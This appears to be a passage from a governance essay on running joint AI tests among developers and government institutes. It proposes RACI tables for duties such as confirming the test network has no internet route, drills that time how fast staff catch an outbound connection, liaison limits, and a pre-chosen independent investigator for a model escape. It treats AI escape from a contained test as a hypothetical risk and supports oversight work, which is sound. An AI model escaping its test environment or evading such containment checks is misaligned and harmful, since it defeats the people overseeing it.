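The ECB gives the parties to a bank test a "RACI matrix", a table showing who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. The parties to a joint AI test could fill one in within a few days. One row might cover checking that the network has no route to the internet. A named engineer at Cedar would do the check, the director would answer for it, security staff from Alder and Birch would also try to find a route, and both institutes would receive the result before the run starts.

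Each row should have only one name in the accountable column. A row that lists "Cedar and the developers" leaves the problem of many hands unsolved. The table should also identify the "operator", who has most of the duties under the American agencies' ten practices. The parties could publish the table without the staff names.

The research on the Incident Command System suggests that having a table does not ensure anyone will follow it. The parties could rehearse with a harmless program that tries to connect to an outside computer they control, and time how long it takes someone to notice and stop it. If that takes 40 minutes, they should fix the problem before they bring in a model without safeguards.

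### Liaisons with defined limits

The five parties would still need liaisons, since some information can't be shared with everyone. For instance, an American official may have to decide how much of a classified finding Birch can receive. But each liaison should have a written list of what he can pass on immediately, what needs approval and how long approval may take. A report of an escape should go to all parties immediately, without waiting for a superior's approval.

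The limits also protect the liaison. If everybody knows that he can't agree to a wider scope or a longer test, they have less reason to press him for one. He should also never be the only channel. In bank tests, the control team lead is the testers' main contact, but the ECB wants the test manager to have direct access to the testers when needed.

Liaisons between governments also need an agreed threshold for raising the alarm. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that such thresholds work only if it is clear what counts as an incident and who has which data at each stage. In the invented test, the British institute might see Alder's records but not Birch's. If the threshold depended on how both companies' agents behaved, British staff could not tell whether the agents had crossed it.

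### An investigator chosen in advance

After an escape, each of the five parties would have reason to prefer an investigator likely to blame somebody else. They should therefore choose one before the test, before they know who will face blame. The investigator should work for none of them, hold the necessary security clearances, and have a contractual right of access to the records, the model and the messages about who was meant to check the network. The investigator should also be free to choose the questions, which METR and Redwood Research could not fully do when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

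Choosing the investigator early also helps preserve evidence. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a self-described early-stage proposal, makes this the first priority, before anyone's preferred explanation becomes the official one. An investigator already under contract can order evidence preserved within minutes, while one appointed three weeks later may find that a developer has deleted the model or a contractor has rebuilt the network.

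It may be hard to find someone suitable, because few people understand frontier models, hold a clearance and have no ties to any developer. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests a compromise for its working groups. The groups would be independent of the developers whose reports they receive but would include some of those developers' technical staff. Rules would keep these staff out of cases involving their own employer. An investigator could borrow an engineer from a third developer on similar terms.

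The American and British governments might also refuse to show their secrets to the same person. Each could then appoint its own investigator, provided the two agree on a single timeline of what the agents did and give it to the victims. The police, a regulator or a court could still investigate as well.
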